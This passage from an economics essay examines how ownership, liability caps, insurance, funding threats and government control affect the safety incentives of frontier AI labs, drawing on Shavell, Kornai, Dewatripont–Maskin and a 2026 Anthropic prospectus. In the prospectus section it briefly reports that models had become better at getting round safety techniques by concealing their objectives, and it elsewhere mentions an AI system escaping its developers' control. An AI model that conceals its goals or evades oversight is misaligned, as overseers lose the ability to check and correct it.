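Insurance could in principle fix the judgment-proof problem. If the law made the lab insure itself for the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion a year without the precaution and $50 billion with it. The lab would then spend $20 billion on the precaution to save $50 billion in premiums. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, so Trout argues that only a legal requirement can solve the problem.

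The insurer must be able to check whether the lab has taken the precaution and estimate how much it helps. If the premium stays the same whatever the lab does, insurance makes the lab less careful, because the insurer bears losses that the lab would have borne. An insurer setting the premium would lack the same evidence that an owner lacks.

No insurer could sell $10 trillion of cover either. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, according to the broker Aon. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), although one person told the newspaper the real figure was much lower. $300 million is 0.003 per cent of the loss in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, which suggests their insurance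 was too small even for ordinary legal claims.

Since then, insurers have become warier of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. By July 2026 insurers appeared to be preparing for wider exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

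Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to help build an AI insurance market. His aim differs from Shavell's because he wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. The exclusions that insurers requested in 2025 also relate more to businesses that use AI than to the labs that build it. Still, insurers who struggle to price the risk of chatbot mistakes are poorly placed to price the risk of a catastrophe.

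Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a specialised insurer could do better. He would require a few large developers to buy cover for catastrophes from a single insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. Because one lab's disaster would cost the others money, each would have a reason to want the rest inspected. He would forbid a lab to rely on an insurer it alone owned. The shared insurer could also pay for safety research that no single lab would fund. Trout cites car insurers, which jointly set up an institute to develop safety technology and rate how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

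Trout also acknowledges examples that support sceptics, in which insurers underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through box-ticking and by hiding information. Car insurers also had millions of accidents to learn from. And Trout counts any rare, sudden loss above $100 million as catastrophic, a threshold 100,000 times smaller than the $10 trillion in the example. A mutual might make labs more careful about accidents costing around $100 million but be unable to pay for one costing around $10 trillion.

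State labs would probably have no insurer, since governments usually bear their own losses. Public ownership would then remove the insurer as a possible outside inspector.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power stations can also cause more harm than their owners could pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners are liable only up to the amount of insurance available to their industry, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. Each owner buys private insurance, and after a large accident all of them must pay into a shared fund. In 2024 the insurance and the fund together came to about $16 billion.

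A liability cap speeds up compensation, but Kierans and colleagues point out that it does not limit the harm. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion, or nearly $200 billion. Japanese law did not cap the liability of the plant's owner, Tepco, but Tepco could not pay, and the state took a majority of its voting shares in 2012.

Kierans and colleagues would nevertheless use liability caps to encourage AI labs to adopt rigorous safety standards, and have a federal body certify the labs that did. They would also hold labs responsible for harm caused by others misusing their systems, much as a nuclear operator is liable if poor security lets someone else cause harm.

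The cap would further weaken the financial incentive. If a lab's liability stopped at $16 billion, the precaution in the example would be worth $80 million to it instead of $5 billion. The certifying body would therefore have to explicitly require the precaution. That would work for good record-keeping or secure storage of models, but not for a precaution whose value nobody could establish.

### What Anthropic told investors

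Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. In Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, these warnings take up 93 of 335 pages, according to the Associated Press story by Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. One is that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

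Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure whether the models share its aims "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models' abilities may also advance faster than the company can develop and test safeguards. A week later, Anthropic added that AI might "imminently" speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

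Anthropic says in its prospectus that its present insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, as quoted by Nolan. Anthropic's insurance already did not cover all of a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

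Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the control of AI mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus describes AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover that harm. A prospectus exists to protect investors, so it is bound to treat harm to others mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and lost business. Shavell's theory predicts that a judgment-proof firm will view harm to others the same way.

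Investors still paid more for the shares than the price range Anthropic had first suggested. We can infer very little from this about how likely they think extinction is, because Anthropic shares and government bonds would both be worthless if everyone died. A purely financial investor choosing between them would therefore ignore extinction and worry only about disasters that ruin the company but leave other investments intact.

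### When nobody is left to pay

No one could collect damages or insurance after extinction, but the founder of a private lab and the official in charge of a state lab would both die. If fear of dying guided their decisions, it might not matter who owned the lab.

But safety would cost the founder and the official different amounts. Suppose a $20 billion precaution would cut the yearly chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a founder owns 2 per cent of the lab. His share of the cost would be $400 million, so self-interest would lead him to pay only if he valued his life at more than $80 billion. The official would pay only as a taxpayer. Her share would be $125 if 160 million taxpayers split the cost equally, which is worthwhile if she values her life at more than $25,000. If only money mattered, the official should be far more careful than the founder. But she could lose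 that incentive if the precaution delayed a project her career depended on.

The two jobs may also attract people with different views of the risk. Anyone who thinks a lab is likely to kill them has a good reason not to work there. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher left warning that labs were "gambling with our lives". Trout expects overconfidence to be common among founders in a young industry. But some who stay also see a serious risk. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Officials reach their posts by other routes, and may know much less about the danger.

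Private labs do not always press ahead, either. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. The delay shows that a private lab will sometimes slow down before any law requires it, but it does not show whether the lab's leaders feared for their lives, their customers or their reputation.

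The number of owners also matters. Suppose five labs are each deciding whether to release a system that could kill everyone, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one releases it. A single owner with the same fear of death and the same judgement would release it 20 per cent of the time. Nationalising every American lab under one authority could therefore reduce the risk even if officials were no wiser than founders, though foreign labs would still make their own decisions. Nationalising only one of the five would not reduce the risk in this way, because five owners would still be deciding separately.

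Hope of a longer life can also outweigh fear of death. The economist Charles Jones (2024) found in *The A.I. Dilemma* that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction if they expect AI to lengthen their lives than if they expect it only to make them richer. An ageing founder and an ageing president might both find that trade attractive, to the detriment of younger people, who have more years to lose.

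Owners could all be equally cautious and still be far too careless, because someone who cares only about their own survival counts only one of more than eight billion lives.

### How much should an unlikely disaster count?

An owner who does care about everyone faces a different difficulty, which the economist Martin Weitzman described in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers rare and extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the chance of a loss falls much faster than the loss grows, but in a fat tail it falls slowly enough that huge losses can dominate the average.

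Weitzman argued that not knowing how widely outcomes vary makes the tail of their distribution fatter. Scientists with limited data must allow for the possibility that outcomes vary much more than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a fat tail, even if the tail would be thin once the spread was known. Weitzman also made the standard assumption that an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing. In his model, society would then give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more after a catastrophe. He did not take this result literally. He could make the amount finite by limiting how bad the worst case could be, but it then depended heavily on the limit he chose.

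A simpler example in dollars shows the same sensitivity. In every row of the table below, the yearly chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 1 per cent, and smaller losses are ignored. The rows differ only in how quickly the chance falls as losses get larger.

| How the chance falls beyond $1 trillion | Expected loss if the worst case is $10 trillion | If it is $1,000 trillion | If it is $1 million trillion |
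|---|---|---|---|
| By half for every extra $1 trillion | $24 billion | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| To a tenth when the loss is 10 times as large | $33 billion | $79 billion | $148 billion |
| To a tenth when the loss is 100 times as large | $53 billion | $622 billion | $20 trillion |

An owner could not work out which row is right from any record of small accidents. The choice of column is partly a moral judgement. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion, and including future generations would raise the figure.

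A private owner who can lose only $1 trillion would count an expected loss of $10 billion in every cell, because others bear any loss beyond $1 trillion. A benevolent government would have to count the full loss, so its decisions depend on assumptions it cannot test. Given the same evidence, one such government might allow a release that another would spend trillions to prevent.

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2011) showed that Weitzman's extreme result holds only under special conditions. One is that people would give up almost everything to avoid even a minute chance of losing all they have, but people who drive cars or cross roads plainly don't behave that way. He also argued that society can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

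The point about behaviour applies to AI as much as to climate change, and it is a good reason for a government not to spend without limit on every imaginable disaster. But it doesn't settle which row of the table the government should use. A government's chance to change course depends on how a catastrophe would unfold. It would have time to respond if AI systems gradually took over important decisions and made them badly, but it might have none if a system caused a catastrophe within days of escaping its developers' control.

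## Does the threat of losing funding make a lab safer?

A funder can threaten to cut off a lab's funding, even though no funder can make a lab pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab owns. Frontier labs spend billions of dollars a year, so their managers should take such a threat seriously. Economists became interested in these threats largely because socialist governments rarely carried them out.

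### State firms that never failed

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how socialist governments treated state firms that lost money. The governments covered the losses with subsidies, new loans or higher prices for the firm's goods, and almost never let a firm go bankrupt. Managers learned to expect this and paid little attention to profit. Kornai called the problem the soft budget constraint. It also occurs under capitalism, though usually in a milder form. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives the American rescue of savings and loan institutions as an example.

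Most early explanations were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can have the same problem. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003), a later survey, sets out the 1995 model.

In the model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. She knows whether the project is good or poor, but the bank does not. A good project finishes on time and pays for itself. A poor one is still unfinished when the first loan runs out, and the bank must then decide whether to lend more.

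Suppose setting up a project costs 1 and finishing a poor one costs another 1. The finished project yields 1.5 in total. If the bank stops funding the project after setup, it can sell the unfinished project for 0.2.

| What the bank does with a poor project | Spends | Gets back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never starts it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts it and gives up | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Starts it and finishes it | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

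The bank should never have started the project, because it costs 2 and yields only 1.5. But by the time the bank discovers this, it has already spent the first 1. It then pays the second 1, because finishing brings in 1.5, a gain of 0.5, while giving up brings in only 0.2.

The manager gains something from a finished project, perhaps a better reputation, and loses out if the bank abandons it. If she believed the bank would abandon a poor project, she would not propose one. She proposes it because she can work out that the bank will pay to finish it. Dewatripont and Maskin consider softness "normal", so for them the puzzle is how any funder manages to be hard. A government that cared about everyone's welfare would be even softer than the bank, because it would count the manager's gain as a further reason to finish the project.

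### Why several funders can be tougher than one

Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading the money among several funders. Suppose the first bank has only 1 to lend to the project, so a second bank would have to pay to finish it. The yield of 1.5 depends on how closely the first bank supervised the early work, and the second bank cannot see that supervision. The first bank would have to share the proceeds, so it has less reason to supervise. If the yield falls to 1.1 as a result, finishing the project gains only 0.1, and selling it for 0.2 is better. The manager can expect the project to be abandoned, so she never proposes it.

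The result depends on the number of funders, who could be public or private. Maskin and Xu describe the argument that China hardened its firms' budgets by moving money from the central government to local governments, which could not afford to rescue every firm that lost money. A government could likewise fund several labs through separate agencies with fixed budgets. A private lab inside a very rich company, however, could have a soft budget.

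Ownership does matter in other models in Maskin and Xu's survey. In David Li's model, public ownership gives managers a say in whether their own projects continue, so projects go on even when the bank would rather stop them. In Klaus Schmidt's model, ownership gives the government inside information about a firm's costs. The government then cannot hold back subsidies when costs are high, so it may do better to sell the firm and give up that information.

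If Schmidt's argument applies to AI, a government that bought a lab to learn about its safety would also find it harder to cut off the lab's funding.

### When the dangerous project pays on time

A funder can carry out a threat only if something prompts it to act. In these models, that happens when a poor project fails to finish and its manager has to ask for more money. But a dangerous AI project may finish early and make a large profit, so its manager may never have to ask.

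Suppose a lab can choose between two projects that each cost 1 and finish on time. The safe one returns 1.2. The unsafe one skips some safety work and returns 1.4, but has a 1 per cent chance of imposing a loss of 1,000 on the public.

| | Safe project | Unsafe project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 |
| Return to the funder if nothing goes wrong | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Average loss to the public | 0 | 10 |
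| Average result for society | 0.2 | −9.6 |
| Does the manager need a second loan? | No | No |

Nobody asks the funder for more money, so it never has to decide whether to stop the unsafe project. It sees only that one project earns more than the other, and it would learn little about the risk from several good years in a row.

A hard budget constraint can push a lab towards the unsafe project. Suppose the lab owes its funders 1.3. With the safe project, it would be 0.1 short, and a funder that keeps its word would close it. With the unsafe project, it would have a 99 per cent chance of paying in full, so even a manager who wanted to be careful would have to choose that project to keep the lab open. Under a soft budget constraint, the funder would cover the missing 0.1. The lab could then choose the safe project and survive, and the public would avoid an average loss of 10.

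But a soft budget gives the manager no reason to choose the safe project, so it helps only if she already wants to be careful. She might use her freedom to test models for longer, or to buy more computing power and build a more dangerous model sooner.

Telling a private funder about the risk would not necessarily help either. An investor can lose only the 1 they put in, so with a 1 per cent chance of disaster the unsafe project is worth about 1.39 to them (99 per cent of 1.4), still more than the safe project's 1.2. They would prefer the unsafe project until the chance of disaster reached about 14 per cent, but for society it becomes the worse choice above 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. A benevolent government that knew the risk was 1 per cent would refuse the unsafe project, but one that didn't know would compare the same 1.4 and 1.2 as an uninformed investor.

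Hard budgets also affect which labs survive. Suppose there are ten labs, five with safe projects that carry no risk and five with unsafe projects that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 per cent. If funders close the safe labs because they earn less, and copies of the five unsafe labs replace them, the chance rises to 9.6 per cent.

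### Funders who cannot wait

Some safety work pays off commercially, but slowly. Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing money among small funders discourages poor projects, but also good ones that take a long time. Suppose a lab could spend 2 over two periods on a well-tested model that yields 2.6, a gain of 0.6. A rushed version would cost 1 and yield 1.4, a gain of 0.4. If the manager cannot count on a second loan, she will choose the rushed version. An outside funder may be unable to tell whether a lab is late because it is testing carefully or because it is badly run.

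In Dewatripont and Maskin's fuller model, the market can settle into either of two patterns. Either banks are small and every project is short, or banks are big and good managers take on long projects, whose profits more than cover the losses on the poor projects that also get funded. Everyone is at least as well off in the second pattern, but no single bank can bring it about by growing. They thought the first pattern resembled American and British finance at the time, and the second resembled German and Japanese finance.

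A state that funded a lab for decades could, like a big bank, wait for slow safety work to produce results, and so could a rich private parent company. Either would also end up funding some projects that it should have stopped.

### Cutting off a lab that reports trouble

A funder could give a lab the incentive it lacks to improve safety by threatening to withdraw funding after a serious incident. This would work well if the funder could see every incident. Otherwise it would have to rely on the lab's reports, and the threat would give the lab a reason to hide incidents.

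Banks with bad loans present regulators with a similar problem. In a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries that Maskin and Xu summarise, a banker who expects to be dismissed if the bank fails will hide its losses by lending more to borrowers who cannot repay, while one who knows that failure is never punished will exaggerate the losses to get a bigger rescue. The model's solution is for the government to buy the bad loans at prices designed to discourage both hiding and exaggerating losses.

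A funder could pay a lab for reporting dangerous behaviour in its models, as long as the payment was too small to make inventing incidents worthwhile. That would help if the staff knew about dangers the funder couldn't see, but not if the staff were unaware of them too, because they would have nothing to report.

### Choosing projects before they start

A funder that is unwilling to stop projects once they have started has good reason to choose them carefully. *Innovation and bureaucracy under soft and hard budget constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) uses this idea to explain why socialist economies were bad at innovation.

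In their model, nobody knows at first whether a project is good or poor. The innovator finds out during research, but the funder doesn't. For example, if research costs 0.5, development costs 1.5 and a good project yields 2.5 on average, the gain is 0.5. A poor project needs another 1.5 to yield the same amount, so it loses 1 overall.

If the state is the only funder, it will finish the poor project, because by then spending another 1.5 brings in 2.5. The innovator expects this and carries on even after she learns that the project is poor. If she has several private investors, she expects them to refuse the final payment, so she stops after the research stage and they lose only 0.5.

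Suppose that four of six projects are good and two are poor. Private investors gain 2 on the good ones and lose 1 on the poor ones. The state gains 2 on the good ones but loses 2 on the poor ones. It can do better by having committees and experts screen the projects beforehand. Maskin and Xu say that such screening works less well than selecting projects once their prospects are clear. For simplicity, suppose that it rejects every poor project but also some good ones.

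| How the funder handles six projects | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Private investors, no screening | 1 |
| State, no screening | 0 |
| State, screening that rejects half of the good projects | 1, minus the cost of screening |
| State, screening that rejects three quarters of the good projects | 0.5, minus the cost of screening |

Private investors could also screen projects, but in this example screening would not raise their gain. They rely on stopping poor projects later. An earlier version of the theory, *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), calls the two parts of the state's problem "too-early-to know" and "too-late-to stop".

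State-run industries do better when experts can judge projects in advance. Maskin and Xu argue that Soviet aerospace did well because scientists already understood the physics, so committees could judge a design on paper, while Soviet computing did badly because the science was new when the first computers were being developed. Similarly, the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) contrasts Zelenograd, the centrally controlled Soviet technology city, with the freer experimentation of Silicon Valley, and warns that centralising AI could hold back its economic benefits.

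Soft budgets may not fully explain the Soviet record on innovation. In *Innovation in centralized organizations*, Chulkov (2014) favours an explanation based on who has to approve an idea. A proposal in a hierarchy needs approval at every level, whereas an innovator who is turned down in a decentralised economy can try someone else.

Suppose each reviewer approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of poor ones, and that reviewers make independent mistakes. If two reviewers must both approve a project, 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of poor ones get through. If approval from either is enough, the figures are 96 per cent and 51 per cent. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, therefore lets through far fewer poor projects but also rejects many more good ones, even if its budget is perfectly hard. On this account, a state lab with many layers of approval might be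 cautious about new projects whether or not it could stop them later.

### Can early screening catch a dangerous project?

In the Qian–Xu model, private investors have the advantage of being able to stop a project once it goes wrong. They lose that advantage if the first clear sign of trouble is a catastrophe. Early screening then looks like the better method, and a benevolent government has more reason to pay for it than investors who can lose only their own money.

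But the six-project example assumes that screening never passes a poor project, which no real committee could guarantee. The two AI projects from earlier, one with an average gain of 0.2 and the other with an average loss of 9.6, show how much this assumption matters. Suppose half of all proposals are unsafe.

| How the funder screens | Average result per proposal |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | −4.7 |
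| Judges 77 per cent of proposals correctly | −1.0 |
| Judges 98 per cent correctly | About 0 |
| Never makes a mistake | 0.1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |

The 77 per cent is the earlier estimate for humans judging safety research proposals, which is a different and possibly easier task. Screening that good would prevent most of the loss, but the funder would do even better by refusing every project, because one unsafe project does as much harm as 48 safe ones do good.

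If each project also brought society an extra 4, say through medical discoveries, the same 77 per cent screening would produce an average gain of about 1 per proposal, which is better than the zero from refusing every proposal. The funder therefore needs to know roughly how large the benefits and dangers are before it can tell whether its experts are good enough.

Even in aerospace, Soviet officials approved some poor projects. Harrison's *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* examines an attempt between 1932 and 1939 to power aircraft with steam turbines. The officials who funded it had biased information. Once they had sunk money into a project, its budget was often loose, though they tightened it from time to time. They eventually ended the work. But a steam engine that cannot power an aircraft is an obvious failure, whereas a dangerous AI model might look like a success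 until it caused a disaster.

AI today resembles early computing more than rocketry, because no established theory lets a committee predict from a plan whether the finished model will be dangerous. Soviet computing suffered mainly because committees rejected good projects. A committee screening AI projects could make the same mistake, and could also approve something catastrophic. It could guard against that by rejecting nearly everything unfamiliar, but this would block unusual ideas for making AI safe as well as for making it powerful.

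Qian and Xu point out in their earlier paper that centralised economies run fewer research projects in parallel, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If each approach to a safety problem had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, trying ten would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, while trying three would give only 27 per cent. A funder would therefore do better to screen strictly before the most powerful models are trained, but to fund many small safety projects with little screening.

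The screener and the funder can also be different bodies, as they are for medicines. Guo and colleagues find that drug companies that form more research alliances with small independent firms invent more new types of drug, though this may be partly because companies with good prospects attract more partners. Private firms choose which drugs to develop, and a government regulator decides which are safe enough to sell. A government could license AI training in the same way without owning a lab. But it would lack one of the drug regulator's main tools, a trial that can reveal danger after harming only a few patients, because nobody can test a global catastrophe on a small scale.

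### Private labs with soft budgets

Private labs can also expect help from the government. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of chips for data centres. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent to Sam Altman the following January. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reported her explanation that guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing".

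She was right that a federal guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing. If lenders saw a 10 per cent chance of losing all of a $100 billion loan, they would want about $111 billion back, ignoring ordinary interest. With a full guarantee, they would accept $100 billion, and taxpayers would bear an average loss of $10 billion. The lenders would also have little reason to check whether the data centres were a good idea.

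Friar withdrew the remark within days. She wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

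Warren was not reassured. Her letter pointed out that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not industry-wide help, which would benefit OpenAI too. In October 2025, the company had asked the government to consider grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment that data centres need. It had also asked the government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes a further request for guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President support industries important to national defence.

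At the time, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years and had annualised revenue of about $20 billion. Warren had written to the White House in November to ask about its plans for supporting AI companies, but it did not reply, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

None of this shows that a rescue was planned, but the denials don't show that OpenAI faced a hard budget constraint. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the bank would also like to promise at the start that it will never lend more, but the promise isn't credible because breaking it later is profitable. A government may also have political reasons to break such a promise.

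*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government rescue the two labs by taking them over if they fail as businesses. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Public agencies would develop the models, much as national laboratories do research, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders call the labs "too valuable to let die", which is also the bank's reason for finishing a poor project.

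Their plan is still untested. Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's shares in November, so the markets have not rejected the company.

Under Schneier and Sanders's proposal, executives and investors would get no golden parachute from the rescue, and researchers' pay would fall towards civil service levels. Investors would therefore still face a hard constraint, but researchers who cared mainly about the work might not, because they would keep their projects and could even prefer a public employer. The prospect of a rescue might encourage these researchers to take financial risks that worried their investors.

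A lab could be most dangerous just before the government takes it over. A lab that must pay its funders 1.3 or pass to the government is in the same position as the lab in the earlier example. Its investors lose everything if it chooses the safe project and will probably keep their money if it chooses the unsafe one. A government that planned to rescue failing labs would need to watch them most closely when they were short of money, or step in before they became desperate.

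After the takeover, Congress could let the lab spend longer on safety. But if the lab were too valuable to lose, Congress could not credibly threaten to close it for being careless. It could threaten to dismiss the lab's leaders, but they would then have the same reason to hide bad news as the bankers with bad loans.

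## What if the government that owns the lab does not want more safety?

A government will press its own lab to be careful only if the officials in charge want it to be. They may also want money, votes or a military advantage, and a catastrophe will probably not happen while they are in office.

### Bribes and jobs

In the model of Hart and colleagues, corrupt politicians privatise too much, and politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little. The first result depends on how large a bribe each choice can bring. Suppose running a prison will create a surplus of $10 million. A private owner will later bargain with an honest official and get half, so rival bidders would pay the politician a bribe of up to $5 million. Nobody would pay a bribe for the warden's job, because the official could replace the warden before he had a contract.

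Politicians can reward supporters, such as public-sector unions, more easily in a public organisation. Hart and colleagues note that the resulting overstaffing can push quality above the efficient level, and suggest Air France and Lufthansa as possible cases. A state lab with too many safety testers would be wasteful but not dangerous, provided the testers were competent. A lazy politician, like a corrupt one, makes private supply riskier because he writes bad contracts and fails to enforce them.

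Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had already studied self-interested politicians in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). In their model, a politician wants a firm to employ more people than it needs, and the firm's manager wants money. The politician can offer subsidies and the manager can offer bribes. If nothing limits these payments, the firm employs the same number of people whoever controls it, and control affects only who pays whom.

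The same reasoning applies to a rushed AI release. Suppose a minister would give up $30 million in subsidies and favours to have a model released before an election, and the rush would cost the lab's manager $20 million. A minister who controlled the lab would order the early release, and one who didn't would get it by offering the manager subsidies and favours worth between $20 million and $30 million. If the rush would cost the manager $40 million instead, he would bribe a minister who controlled the lab to drop the order, or turn down the subsidies if he controlled it himself. Whoever owns the lab, the minister gets the early release when it costs the manager $20 million but not when it costs him $40 million.

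This kind of ownership irrelevance doesn't depend on ignorance. It requires a minister and a manager who will trade anything at the right price, but neither has to consider the harm to the public. In *A Theory of Privatisation* (1996), Maxim Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argued that privatisation can work because such deals are difficult in practice. Voters object more to subsidising a private firm than to waste inside a state one.

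### An official who cares less about harm

Neither bribes nor jobs make an official indifferent to danger as such. To include indifference in the property-rights model, let μ be the weight that the official gives to harm. The public condition from the earlier solution becomes:

(λ/2)(c′(e) − μb′(e)) = 1

A benevolent official has a μ of 1 and counts harm in full. When μ is 0, the damage drops out and the condition becomes (λ/2)c′(e) = 1, which is the same condition as for a benevolent official who cannot see the damage and assumes there is none. So the manager searches equally hard for savings in both cases, and the public suffers the same harm.

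More generally, the result depends on how much weight the official gives to harm, multiplied by how much harm he believes there is. The table uses the earlier example, in which each dollar saved actually causes 90 cents of damage and nobody can replace the manager. Effort and results are in millions of dollars.

| Weight on harm (μ) | Damage the official believes a dollar saved does | Manager's effort | Result for society |
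|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cents | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| ½ | 90 cents | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 45 cents | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| 0 | 90 cents | 25 | −15 |
| 1 | None | 25 | −15 |

So when the manager proposes a particular saving, an official who means well but lacks information makes the same decision as one who doesn't care about safety. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether the official was callous or mistaken.

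Even an indifferent public owner does better here than a private one, whose result is −80, because the public manager still has to share his savings. The public manager would cut costs as hard as the private one only if the official gained about $1.11 from every dollar of damage. That could happen if the official wanted what causes the damage, such as a model that helps him spy on opponents.

When the harm is very large, even slight concern about it can be enough to make an official refuse. The saving in the earlier example does 10,000 times more damage than it is worth. An official who knew this would refuse it even if he gave the harm only a thousandth of its proper weight, but a fully benevolent official who underestimated the harm by a factor of 100,000 would approve it. Informed people disagree about catastrophic risk by factors of a thousand or more, so officials' beliefs may matter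 more than how much they care. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because people who want a project to go ahead find it easier to believe that it is safe.

### Where intentions still count

An official who can't judge individual cost savings can still ban a whole class of them. Suppose he thinks there is a one in ten chance that shortening safety tests does $20 of damage for each dollar saved, and otherwise none. The expected damage is $2 per dollar saved, so a benevolent official would ban the practice without learning whether it does damage. An official who gave harm less than half its proper weight would allow it.

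Officials also set the pace of development. If each new generation of models carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, four generations would carry a 3.9 per cent chance, whether the lab built them in one year or in four. Slowing down helps only if the lab uses the time to make the models safer. If extra safety work halved the risk of each generation, the total would fall to about 2 per cent. A benevolent official might accept the delay, but one who mainly wanted to stay ahead of a rival country would not.

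An official's intentions matter perhaps most when he decides whether to investigate. In the worked example, suppose he thinks savings are equally likely to be harmless or to do 90 cents of damage per dollar. Society's expected gain is $22.7 million if he acts on the average damage, and $37.9 million if he learns the actual damage before the manager starts looking for savings. A benevolent official would therefore pay up to about $15 million for an investigation. An indifferent one would pay nothing, because he would approve the savings whatever the investigators found. He might even prefer not to know, since a written warning would make his approval harder to defend later.

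### The Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought in public over limits on AI. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used its models.

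In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to guard against sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

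The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

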